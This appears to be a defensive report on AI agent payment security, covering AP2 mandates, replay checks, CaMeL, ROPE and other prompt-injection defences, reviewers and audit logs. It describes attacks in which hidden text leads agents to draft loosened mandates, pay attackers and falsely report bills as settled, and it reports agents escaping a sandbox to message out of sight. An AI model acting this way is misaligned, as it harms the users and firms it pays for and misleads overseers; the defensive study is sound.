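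Ten trials show that the ranking attack worked, but they are too few to show how often it would work. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 69% to 100%, and two leaks out of ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The trials also used a single shopping task, which limits how far the result generalizes. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, so its weakness seems to depend heavily on the wording of the attack and the design of the system.

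Debi and colleagues measured rankings, not completed purchases. A user who saw the basket might have rejected the six obviously wrong products, though probably not all of the four plausible ones. Version 0.2 would add some protection when the user is absent, because a planted shoe would fail the check if its product number were not on the open mandate's list. But the agent draws up that list. If the hidden instruction reaches the agent before the user signs, the planted shoe may be on the list and would then pass every later check.

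### Replay and mandates used in the wrong place

Using a mandate twice, known as replay, can also do harm. An agent's software may accidentally resend a payment after a slow reply, or an attacker might copy mandates from debugging logs and reuse them.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied replay and the use of a mandate for a different shop or task. They argued that the version of AP2 they examined did not require merchants or payment companies to prevent either. They placed a verifier between agents and the payment system and gave it two additional checks.

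The first ties each mandate to its context. The signed mandate contains

*c* = *H*(task, agent, merchant, permitted action)

and the verifier calculates *c* again from the request it receives. If the request comes from another agent or goes to another merchant, the values differ and the verifier refuses it.

The second check ensures that each mandate works only once. Each mandate contains a unique number, which the verifier looks up and records in a single step, so two copies that arrive together cannot both succeed.

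Lan and colleagues tried the checks separately and together against simulated attacks:

| Checks in use | Same purchase repeated | Mandate moved to another shop or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Allowed | Allowed |
| With context check | Allowed | Blocked |
| With single-use check | Blocked | Allowed |
| With both | Blocked | Blocked |

The single-use check misses a mandate that is moved to the wrong shop before its first use. The complete verifier blocked every attack and no legitimate request, but the simulated attacks broke the same rules that the verifier enforced, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The test is better evidence that the two checks solve different problems and that both add little delay. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, of which the two new checks accounted for 1.2.

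The storage figures need more caution. The list of used numbers took up about 12 megabytes, but the test lasted only ten seconds, so it covered at most 100,000 mandates. The verifier could also delete each number after a short window, 60 seconds in the main design, because it refused older mandates anyway. If an open mandate is valid until Friday, the verifier has to keep its record until then. At the same rate of requests, five days of records would contain 4.3 billion entries and take up roughly 520 gigabytes. A payment network could store that much, but it would need a different kind of system from the one tested.

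A strict single-use rule can also confuse an honest agent. If a payment succeeds but the reply gets lost, the verifier refuses the agent's second attempt, and the agent may conclude that the payment failed. The verifier could instead return the original receipt, as banks do when they recognise a repeated payment reference.

Version 0.2 of AP2 now includes much of the context check. The shared hash ties a payment to one basket, and the agent's key prevents anyone but the agent from using an open mandate. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their checks helps when an attacker manipulates a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

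### Forty-eight threats, eight of them high

*Beyond the Mandate*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed study of version 0.2. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, listed 48 threats across five ways of building an AP2 system. Some involve stolen keys or missing records, but many begin before anyone signs a mandate, in the product descriptions, tool results and messages that an agent reads.

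They gave each threat a score out of 10:

score = 0.97 × (*S* + *A*) / 2

*S* is the threat's severity on CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws. *A* is the sum of ten factors that can make a flaw worse when agents are involved, such as autonomy, memory and tool use. Each factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier is 0.97 because the researchers had demonstrated attacks in a laboratory but had not observed them in real use. The scores assume that the system has no extra defences. The high rating starts at 7.0.

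For example, hostile text that reaches the agent before signing has *S* = 8.3 and *A* = 6.5, for a score of 7.2. Replay has a higher conventional severity, *S* = 8.9, but involves fewer of the agent factors, with *A* = 4. It rates as medium, with a score of 6.3, or 6.7 when several agents can use a mandate at once. This doesn't mean that replay would cost a firm less, because the score partly measures how much a threat depends on agents and doesn't estimate how often an attack would happen.

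The ratings are at least fairly consistent. Eight independent experts scored samples of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original ratings.

The researchers demonstrated attacks that covered all eight high-rated threats and proposed a remedy for each:

| Threat | Possible outcome | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text reaches the agent before signing | The mandate contains the attacker's terms | Track where text came from, and never let a seller's text loosen a condition |
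| A tool supplies misleading values | A limit rises or a condition disappears | Fix the format of tool results, and show the exact limits before signing |
| An update changes an agent's instructions | The agent stops objecting to bad terms | Approve and record each change, and enforce the rule in ordinary software |
| The agent confuses two similar tools | Purchase details reach a rival company | Tie each tool to one server |
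| A shared service doesn't check a caller's role | A merchant uses functions reserved for the credential provider | Require each caller to sign its requests with its identity and role |
| A credential provider mixes up its clients' data | One shop obtains a payment token for another shop's customer | Label every record with its client and check the label |
| The agent accepts an older version of AP2 | Newer protections against replay disappear | Require an exact match, or abandon the purchase |
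| The agent supplies its own fraud-risk data | A stolen card avoids an extra identity check | Accept only signed data from an authorised source |

The last threat shows how a program can depart from the design. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects the risk data, but the researchers found that in Google's sample code the shopping agent filled in the data and nobody checked its source.

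One demonstration combined the first three threats. A user asked for one camera for no more than $50. An update had loosened the instructions of the agent meant to object to mandates that exceeded the user's request. The seller claimed in its terms that the purchase might need some room above the price, and its quote led the shopping agent to draft a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who could be paid. The trusted surface presented the mandate's terms as normal headroom, and the user approved them. The seller then charged $80 for the same camera. Every signature was valid, and the payment stayed within the mandate.

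To prevent this, the researchers propose that the trusted surface show the exact ceiling, flag a mandate that doesn't restrict the payee, and reject a ceiling above the user's limit. Rejecting a ceiling that is too high requires a record of the user's limit that the agent didn't write. If the only record is the agent's summary of the conversation, the trusted surface will be comparing two things the agent wrote.

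These results come from the researchers' own test system, so they show that the attacks are possible but not that they would work on a commercial system. The researchers also wrote a scanner for such weaknesses in AP2 programs. It found between half and all of the threats they tested it on, depending on the type of system.

### Who stops an agent from using a mandate twice?

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they class every language model and agent as a potential attacker. Yet the main rule against reusing an open mandate applies to the shopping agent itself, which must not present the mandate again until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the earlier attempt.

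The firm's open mandates allow one order of 40 boxes from any of three suppliers. An agent under an attacker's control could place a £940 order with each. Each supplier would find an approved product, the right quantity and a valid signature, and none could see the other two orders. The firm would pay £2,820 for 120 boxes.

AP2 does not require any verifier to stop the second order. The merchant must check the signatures, the hash and the conditions, and the credential provider must check the signatures and the conditions. Neither has to check for earlier use. AP2 says only that credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates.

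The rules are stricter for mandates that allow repeated purchases, because enforcing a total budget requires a running total of what has been spent. For example, a running total is compulsory for a monthly paper allowance but not for permission to buy paper once.

This is less contradictory if "shopping agent" includes the ordinary software around the language model. That software can hold the signing key and refuse to sign a second order while the first is pending, regardless of the model's output. AP2 suggests this design and requires protection of the receipts against tampering by the model. One passage assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model, but this may be a drafting error. Even if the duty falls to the signing software, that software belongs to the agent's provider, and a supplier or bank cannot tell from a mandate whether it works.

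The credential provider is the best place for a compulsory check, because the agent needs a token from the provider before it can pay. The provider could record each one-off open mandate, issue a single token for it, and refuse another until it receives a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This would apply Lan and colleagues' single-use rule to the open mandate as well as the closed one. If a mandate allows cards from two credential providers, the providers would need a shared record, just as several verifiers need a shared count of spending against one budget. The firm can avoid this by naming a single card in the mandate.

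### The designers' reply

AP2 aims to constrain agents without requiring anyone to trust them. If hidden text leads the model to a poor choice, the signed conditions should still limit the damage. Mandates and receipts also give card networks evidence for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. Google's designers never claimed that a mandate would make an agent choose well. On this view, mandates secure authorisation and evidence, while someone else is responsible for the agent's judgement.

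This is a reasonable answer to the shoe experiment. If the planted shoes are on the approved list and within the price limit, the user's loss is limited, and ordinary card payments don't guarantee that customers buy the best shoes either. But the answer depends on someone ensuring that each permission is used only once. If an agent can place three orders under a permission for one, the conditions on each order no longer limit the total loss.

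The reply is also hard to reconcile with AP2's description of mandates as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning fixed evidence that the signer cannot later deny. The documentation presents this as protection against an agent that misunderstands a request. Suppose the manager asks for 40 reams of paper and the agent drafts a mandate for 40 boxes, when a box usually holds five reams. If the manager approves it without noticing, the signature proves that the manager approved the wrong quantity, and the supplier could use it against the firm in a dispute.

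People might read an open mandate more carefully than a request to approve one payment. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than individual requests, and an open mandate for a week's purchases resembles a plan. None of these studies tested whether users notice a wrong quantity or spending limit in a mandate.

A firm could rely less on careful reading by having the manager type the quantity and the price limit into the trusted surface, which would then reject any draft that differed. This would catch both the 40 boxes and the $80 camera. It would be less useful to a manager who wants decent paper at a fair price and has no product number to type.

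## What can be checked outside the agent before money moves?

A manager can sign a mandate with the wrong terms because the agent usually drafts the terms, often after reading text that a seller wrote. A check outside the agent can catch such mistakes if it compares the payment with information from neither the agent nor the seller. For the £940 invoice, the firm already has some of this information: a supplier record with a bank account number, a purchase order for 40 boxes, and a delivery note.

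Ordinary software can compare the payment with the firm's records. The firm can also use an agent designed so that an invoice's text cannot determine the payee, have a second model or a person review the payment, or require the supplier's agent to prove its identity. For a regular supplier, comparing the payment with the firm's records is the cheapest check and probably the most reliable. None of these checks works well when the message asking for money is also the only source for the amount and the payee.

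### Changed bank details on the £940 invoice

Suppose a criminal breaks into the supplier's email account, replaces the account number on the invoice and adds a line about a change of bank. The agent treats this as ordinary business news and prepares a payment of £940 to the new account. Before the money leaves, the accounting software applies three fixed tests:

1. Has the firm already paid an invoice with this number? It hasn't, so the payment passes.
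2. Does the amount equal the quantity delivered times the price on the purchase order? The order gives £23.50 a box, and 40 × £23.50 = £940, so the payment passes.
3. Does the account number match the supplier record? It doesn't, so the software holds the payment and shows the manager both numbers.

The manager then rings the supplier on the phone number in the record, since the criminal may have changed the one on the invoice.

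Checking the payee's account number against a stored one works however the criminal words the invoice, whereas filters that look for suspicious text can miss a well-disguised attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to pay a December bill that contained an attack. A filter called PIGuard, which deletes sentences that look like planted instructions, removed most of a crude version addressed to the "AI assistant". They then disguised the attack as a normal bill, with the attacker's account as the payee and a notice of updated payment details. The filter let all of it through, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. A stored account number for that biller would have exposed the change.

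The supplier record used to check an invoice has to be harder to alter than the invoice. If the agent can update supplier details from an email, a criminal can send the new account number first and the invoice a day later, and the two numbers will match. A person should therefore approve changes to bank details, preferably someone who doesn't also release payments.

Fixed rules don't help with a supplier that has no record yet. They also miss a bad order that the agent itself placed. If the agent orders £940 of unwanted toner, the invoice will match the purchase order. And when a supplier genuinely changes its bank, the rules hold every payment until somebody confirms the change.

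### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Fixed rules test a payment that the agent has already proposed. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts what the agent can propose. It builds on a 2023 design by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the paper invoice, the steps are:

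1. The manager asks the agent to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice. A "privileged" model reads this request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account, send the money.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs a figure from the invoice, a "quarantined" model reads the invoice and returns the figure. This model has no tools, so it cannot carry out a hidden command.
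4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value remains untrusted.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tags and allows or refuses the action.

The separation between the two models stops hidden text from adding a second payment to the program. It doesn't stop the text from turning £940 into £9,400, because the quarantined model may return whatever figure the invoice contains. The tags deal with that problem. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies is, in effect:

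send money ⇒ not (payee untrusted or amount untrusted)

Under this rule, the account number must come from the supplier record and the amount from the purchase order or the manager, so the invoice cannot introduce a new payee or raise the price.

CaMeL checks its policies one action at a time, as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. This check can also enforce the order of events, so it could reject a program that would pay a supplier before confirming delivery. It has to consider every path the program might take, and because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

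*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that, without the tags, the quarantined model can copy private notes into an email that the agent was going to send anyway. Adding the tags to the same program keeps the notes private however the quarantined model behaves. But this guarantee fails if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, so the firm should not send a supplier's agent a detailed explanation of why it blocked a payment.

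Tags that follow data but ignore a program's branches are also insufficient for some programs. Suppose a program pays at once if the invoice is marked "urgent" and otherwise waits for the manager. Even if the account and the amount both come from trusted records, whoever wrote "urgent" has caused the payment to skip review.

### When one protected agent instructs another

A firm can lose CaMeL's protection by connecting several agents that each have it. Suppose one agent summarizes invoices and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a payment agent. The coordinating agent treats the summary as untrusted data, but the payment agent receives it as part of its instructions, so its privileged model reads all of it.

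In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with three protected agents. They hid an instruction in a database of job applications and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some of them. The first two agents behaved normally, but the third sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

The proposed remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for untrusted values. The receiving agent's privileged model never receives the untrusted values. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. The weakness is therefore real, but ordinary attacks seldom exploited it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the two channels, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

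### Security and completed work in the AutoDojo tests

A defence can look strong because testers keep using the same attack. In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, with no information about the defence except how often each version had worked. They tested ten defences, including:

- DataFilter, a model that removes planted instructions from text before the agent reads it.
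- Progent, in which a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions and updates the list as the agent works.
- DRIFT, in which a model predicts the steps of the task and judges any departure from them.
- ROPE, which checks where the important values in each action came from.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to the comparison with a supplier record. A model reads only the user's request and account details, then chooses a rule for each sensitive value. For a payment, the rule might require the payee to appear in the request, in a message from an authenticated sender the user named, or in the user's own records. Ordinary software then applies the rule to every payment the agent proposes. Unlike CaMeL, ROPE lets the agent change its plan along the way.

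The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o mini. "Completed" is the share of tasks done with no attack present, and "attacked" is the share of rewritten attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Banking, completed | Banking, attacked | Shopping, completed | Shopping, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 67.4% | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| PIGuard | 56.3% | 56.3% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| DataFilter | 56.3% | 40.3% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
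| Progent | 50.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| DRIFT | 50.0% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.8% | 0.0% | not run | not run |
| ROPE | 50.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 4.4% |

PIGuard blocked every standard attack on the banking tasks but missed more than half of the rewritten ones. CaMeL and ROPE blocked them all. With only 16 banking tasks and 20 shopping tasks, a gap of five or six percentage points in the "completed" columns is a single task.

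GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL is clearer on a better one. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 15 of the 16 banking tasks with no defence, 13 with ROPE and six with CaMeL. Without a defence, 13.2% of the rewritten attacks on that agent succeeded, while none succeeded with either ROPE or CaMeL.

The shopping tasks come from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents 60 tasks that an agent cannot plan fully in advance. For instance, a shop may require a login or email the agent a one-time code. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models the paper reports in detail, because its program is fixed before the agent has seen the shop. It also let no attack through, but since it completed no purchases, this doesn't show that it can prevent wrong ones while allowing correct ones.

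Hiding text from an agent can cause errors. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to send access keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. A defence called PFI had masked the address, so the agent invented one and sent the keys there. An agent that cannot see a supplier's account number might also invent one and send money to it.

ROPE's results are the most encouraging for a firm that wants its agent to finish the job, but Xinhang Ma led both the ROPE and AutoDojo studies, and three co-authors worked on those two and AgentDyn. A test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. ROPE also checks only where a value came from, so if the firm has three suppliers on record, hidden text could still lead the agent to pay the wrong one.

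Some newer models resist these attacks well on their own. Only 1.8% of AutoDojo's rewritten attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) searched more determinedly and succeeded in about half of its attempts, mainly against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, for at most $2 per weakness found. *ASPIRE* chose the user's request as well as the attack, so its success rate isn't comparable with AutoDojo's, but its results still give little reason to rely on the model alone.

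### What a reviewer should see

A reviewer, either a second model or a person, can check whether a purchase makes sense, which can't be determined from a supplier record or a tag. To notice that the agent is buying toner when the office wanted paper, the reviewer needs the manager's original request and the exact goods, payee, account and amount. The matching entries in the firm's records also help. The reviewer is better off not seeing the agent's own explanation or the seller's free text, because either may contain the manipulation that misled the agent.

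Google follows this principle in the agent built into its Chrome browser. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot manipulate it directly. The critic can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Google Cloud says CaMeL partly inspired the design.

The Critic has less context than the agent, which Google accepts because the Critic's task is also simpler. For payments, it matters a great deal which metadata the reviewer sees, because one that sees only "£940 to the usual supplier" will approve the toner order.

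A firm also has to decide how readily the reviewer should block actions. Anthropic's automated checker for Claude Code works in two stages. Together, the stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases of overreach. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% but missed only 6.6%.

With 400 payments a day, of which eight are wrong, the first stage alone would hold about 33 good payments a day and miss one bad payment every two days. Compared with the full checker, it would stop one more bad payment for every 38 extra good ones it held. Checking those 38 at five minutes each would take the manager a little over three hours, which is probably worth it to save £940. This assumes that the manager investigates the 38th held payment as carefully as the first, and Anthropic's experiment with professional testers suggests that few people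 would.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of the same checker in 128 scenarios. The checker failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%. Another Claude model judged which actions were permitted, with human verification. Anthropic's 17% came from real cases of overreach, whereas the stress test varied features such as how many items an action could affect. A firm's own rate will probably depend on how clearly the manager has set out what the agent may buy.

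A veto is worth less if the agent can simply try again. When the Critic rejects an action, it gives the planning model feedback so that it can revise the plan, and when Anthropic's checker blocks a risky action, Claude looks for another route. This is useful when the first attempt was an honest mistake. But if a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad payments and judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of *r* attempts gets through is

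1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*r*</sup>

With *m* at 17%, a bad payment has a 43% chance of getting through in three attempts. Google lets the planner return control to the user after repeated failures. For payments, it seems sensible to be stricter and freeze the invoice after one veto until a person has looked at it.

Rule-based checks work well before human review because they can give the reviewer something specific to investigate, such as "The account on this payment ends in 4471, but our record ends in 9032."

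### Proof of who the other agent is

A digital signature can help the firm's agent check whether a quote comes from software acting for the paper supplier. The software signs each web request with its private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature covers the website, the page, the time and a number used only once, so a copied signature fails if it is reused or sent to another website.

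Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests to help shops distinguish customers' agents from criminals' scripts. A shop looks up the agent's public key and can tell from the signature whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. Because the signature is sent with an ordinary page request, the protocol could also work for agents that use shops' normal web pages.

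The firm, in turn, needs to identify the seller's agent. The supplier could sign its replies in the same way, and the firm could find the supplier's public key in a registry. ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard with a registry of agent identities, is one attempt at this, but Mao and colleagues reported only limited use of it in early 2026.

A credential can state an agent's powers as well as its identity, much as an open mandate does. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes adding a registry where anyone dealing with the agent could check whether the user had withdrawn those powers. A thief who stole the agent's key would still need a credential signed by the user. Acharya reports no measurements and concedes that an agent could still misuse the powers its credential gives it.

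A correctly identified supplier can still overcharge or promise paper it doesn't have. If hidden text takes control of the supplier's agent, the agent's messages will still be signed with the same valid key. In the case of the changed bank details, the criminal controlled the supplier's real email account, so proof that the message came from that account would have made the fraud more convincing.

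Identity doesn't establish authority either. Ma and colleagues give the example of a signed advertisement, which may be genuine even though the user never asked for it. The supplier's sales agent may be entitled to quote a price but not to change the company's bank details. The firm still has to decide what it will accept from each identified sender. ROPE, for example, accepts a value from an authenticated sender only if the user's request named that sender.

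### Cost, delay and payments wrongly held

The extra computing is rarely the main expense, because having somebody sort out a refused payment costs far more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent. If an agent normally processed an invoice for 10p, CaMeL would raise that to about 28p, which hardly matters for a £940 payment.

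| Check | Added work | Legitimate work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with supplier record | A database lookup | Every genuine change of account, until somebody confirms it |
| CaMeL | Nearly three times the text processed | Banking tasks completed fell from 15 to 6 of 16 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| ROPE | One model call per task, then lookups | 96 of 411 attack-free tasks failed after a refusal |
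| Automated reviewer | One or two model calls per action | 0.4% of ordinary actions, 19.8% in the stress test |
| Human reviewer | From 30 seconds to a phone call | Not measured |
| Signed requests | A signature check | Honest agents without a recognised key |

At ROPE's rate, 400 payments a day would produce about 93 refusals, but that estimate is far too high for routine invoices. The test tasks often left important details for the agent to find, and some of them would have failed anyway.

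These tests also treat a refusal as a failure. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. A firm can instead pass a refused payment to the manager, so it loses some time but still gets its paper.

### "Pay whatever this email asks"

Every check in the table except the signature compares the payment with something that existed before the untrusted message arrived, such as a request, a record or a policy. If the manager's only instruction is "pay whatever this email asks", there is very little to compare the payment with, because the email determines the payee, the amount and whether to pay at all. A program can confirm that the payment matches the email, but it would also match if the email were fraudulent.

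Ma and colleagues measured this in AutoDojo by grouping tasks by how much the user had left open. With PIGuard protecting an agent on GPT-4o mini, rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, 31.1% when the agent had to find a detail such as the payee, and 54.2% when the user had left the action itself open.

The last figure is based on only 24 cases from four tasks. An undefended agent showed the same pattern on AgentDyn's larger set of 60 tasks, with rates of 26.1%, 69.4% and 81.6%, but not on the everyday-life tasks within that set. The categories are also somewhat subjective. The AutoDojo study counted eight of the 20 shopping tasks as fully specified, while the ROPE study counted 16.

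Progent and DRIFT kept attacks rare even on open-ended tasks, but largely because they often limited the agent to reading, which stops it from paying genuine bills as well as fraudulent ones.

An electricity bill in the ROPE tests shows why the two are hard to separate. A user asked the agent to fetch the bill from the supplier's website and pay it according to the instructions inside. With no attack under way, the agent prepared the correct payment of 1,810 to the account on the bill. ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared nowhere else, and it would have refused a criminal's account number for the same reason. This kind of problem accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had refused an action.

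A looser rule would have let the agent pay the bill, but it would also have let it pay a forged one. In seven attacks that succeeded against ROPE, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value entirely from text that an attacker could write. A second model could judge whether such a bill looked plausible, but a careful forgery would pass that check.

The user can make a task easier to check by including one fact that another system can confirm. "Follow the instructions in John's email" is open-ended, but it names a sender whose identity the email system can confirm. In one test, naming John was enough for ROPE to let the agent complete his request, while DRIFT and PFI blocked it.

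For its electricity bill, the firm could take the supplier's account number from the signed contract and store it once. It could also set a maximum, such as 20% above the same month's bill last year. Later bills could then vary in amount up to that limit, but payments would go only to the stored account. A person would still have to approve the first payment and any bill over the limit, such as one after an unusually cold month.

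## What should be recorded, and when can the record be trusted?

Some bad payments will get past every check, and people will have to work out what happened from the records. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical dispute in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the user challenges the charge, the shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment firm's records show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

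The shop did nothing obviously wrong. It received a valid access token that allowed the agent to check out, and the user may have approved that token weeks earlier. The shop never received the instruction not to buy, which stayed with the agent provider. That instruction doesn't settle the dispute, because the user could have seen the agent's suggestion and ordered the shirt in person an hour later.

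The most useful evidence would link the user's instruction, saved before the agent starts, to the shop's and the payment firm's own records. The agent's account of its work is usually the least reliable part of the record.

### One task, three companies

Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes a system with five elements:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent at that time, and the task
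- limits that apply only to that task
- a verifiable link between the different companies' records of the transaction
- a check against the limits before each action
- records that reveal any later change

The link between companies could be a task reference, a random string that is unique to one job and contains no name or account number. Engineers already use similar identifiers to trace one operation as it moves between services. For the shirt, the process would be:

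1. The agent provider saves the user's exact words and turns them into limits: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent the power to buy. The user sees these limits and approves them.
2. The provider creates the task reference and signs an authorisation record that ties it to the account, the agent, the task and the limits.
3. The agent includes the reference in every request it sends to a shop.
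4. At checkout, the shop verifies the provider's signature and compares the order with the limits. It refuses the order and records the agent, the reference, the rule, the time and the outcome.
5. The payment firm keeps the same reference with any charge. If the shop skipped its check and charged the card, the user could show that the charge belonged to a task that allowed no purchases.
6. The user gets a short receipt in plain language, which explains that the agent tried to check out and that the shop blocked it.

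The reference is useful because of the signed record, and it does not grant permission by itself. The record also preserves the user's original request, so an investigator can check whether the provider set limits that don't match it.

The shop benefits from making the sale, so relying on it for the main check is awkward. AP2's condition on goods has the same problem. In Luitel's design, the payment firm can also verify the signed record, and it would be safer if the firm refused charges that broke the limits.

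An agent can also leave the reference out, which is a bigger difficulty. If it browses the shop's ordinary web pages with the user's login and saved card, the shop may take it for a human customer. The shop can't refuse every order that lacks a reference, because people shopping for themselves don't have one. Most agent orders on Forter's network now go through ordinary pages, so the scheme would probably miss most agent purchases today.

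AP2 supplies some of the five elements, including signed limits and receipts. Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone would retrieve it. If the shop deletes its records after a month and the user complains after two, those records can no longer be connected to the other companies' evidence.

### How a log can reveal changes

After a complaint, the agent provider might be tempted to change its record of what the user approved. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable by giving each entry a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

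*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

Here *H* is a hash function, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the provider's log. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters, but real ones often have 64.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for a shirt under $30 and says not to buy it | 7c1e | 7c1e |
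| 2 | User approves the limits: search only | b405 | 19fa |
| 3 | Agent attempts checkout at $28 | e83d | 62c7 |

Suppose an employee changes the second entry to "search, and buy if under $30". Anyone who recalculates its hash gets 19fa, which doesn't match the stored b405. The employee can replace b405 with 19fa, but then the third entry's hash, e83d, no longer matches, because it was calculated from b405. So the employee has to replace e83d with 62c7 as well.

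The altered log is now consistent. An ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second, so it can rewrite even a very long log quickly. The chain therefore offers little protection against the company that keeps it unless someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash. If the payment firm received e83d on the day of the order, an auditor can see that the provider's log, which now ends in 62c7, has changed.

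An outside copy also exposes a simpler form of tampering, which is deleting entries from the end of the log. If the employee deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain ending in b405, and only the outside copy of e83d shows that the log used to be longer.

The provider should sign each hash it sends, or it could later accuse the payment firm of inventing e83d. If it sends a hash only once an hour, it can still rewrite up to an hour of entries without detection. The recipients also need to compare the hashes they receive, because the provider could keep two logs and send the hash of one to the shop and the hash of the other to the payment firm.

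### False entries and missing ones

A matching outside hash shows that the entries haven't changed since the provider sent the hash, but not that they were true when recorded. If faulty software wrongly records that the user approved a purchase, the log will preserve that error.

An intact hash chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. In July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. A log that covered only the agents' approved channels could have been intact and still have contained none of those messages.

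The best way to find missing entries is to compare records that different parties keep, as a bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement. If the shop has an order with the task reference but the provider's log shows no checkout attempt, one of the records must be wrong or incomplete. A shared reference lets a program match the entries without guessing from times and amounts.

### The agent's account of its own work

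An agent usually ends a task with a summary, such as "I compared the invoice with the delivery note and paid £940." The summary may leave out something important. For example, the agent might be unable to open the delivery note, pay the invoice anyway, and not mention the problem. Reading the model's written reasoning only partly solves this because, as Han notes, a plausible explanation may not reflect the process that led to the decision.

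An agent can also give a false account without leaving anything out. In the AutoDojo tests, an agent that had paid an attacker reported the bill as settled. Hidden text had misled it about whom to pay, so it repeated the mistake in its summary.

Records from the systems that an agent acts on don't depend on the agent's beliefs about what happened. A bank's entry, for example, shows which account received the money. But each of these records is good evidence of only part of a purchase.

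| Record | Who makes it | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the task | The agent | What the agent told the user | What actually happened |
| Log of requests and replies | Ordinary software around the agent | What the agent read and tried to do | Anything the agent did by another route |
| Order | The shop's software | The goods, the price and the account | Whether a person or an agent placed the order |
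| Charge or transfer | The payment firm or bank | The amount, the payee and the time | What the user wanted |

The log of requests and replies deserves more trust than the model's summary, even though both come from the agent provider. Ordinary software can copy each request as the agent sends it, without asking the model to describe it. The log deserves this trust only if the model can't edit it or switch off the software that writes it.

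### When the log shows the wrong person

A shop or bank can't record which agent acted if the agent signs in as its user. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops sign-in standards, warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that this makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the user's in every audit log. An investigator then can't tell which of them was responsible for an unauthorised action.

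The foundation's members report seeing AI assistants at private equity firms use partners' logins to examine possible mergers, and agents at insurers decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. If someone challenges one of those claim decisions, the log will show the name of an adjuster who may never have seen the claim.

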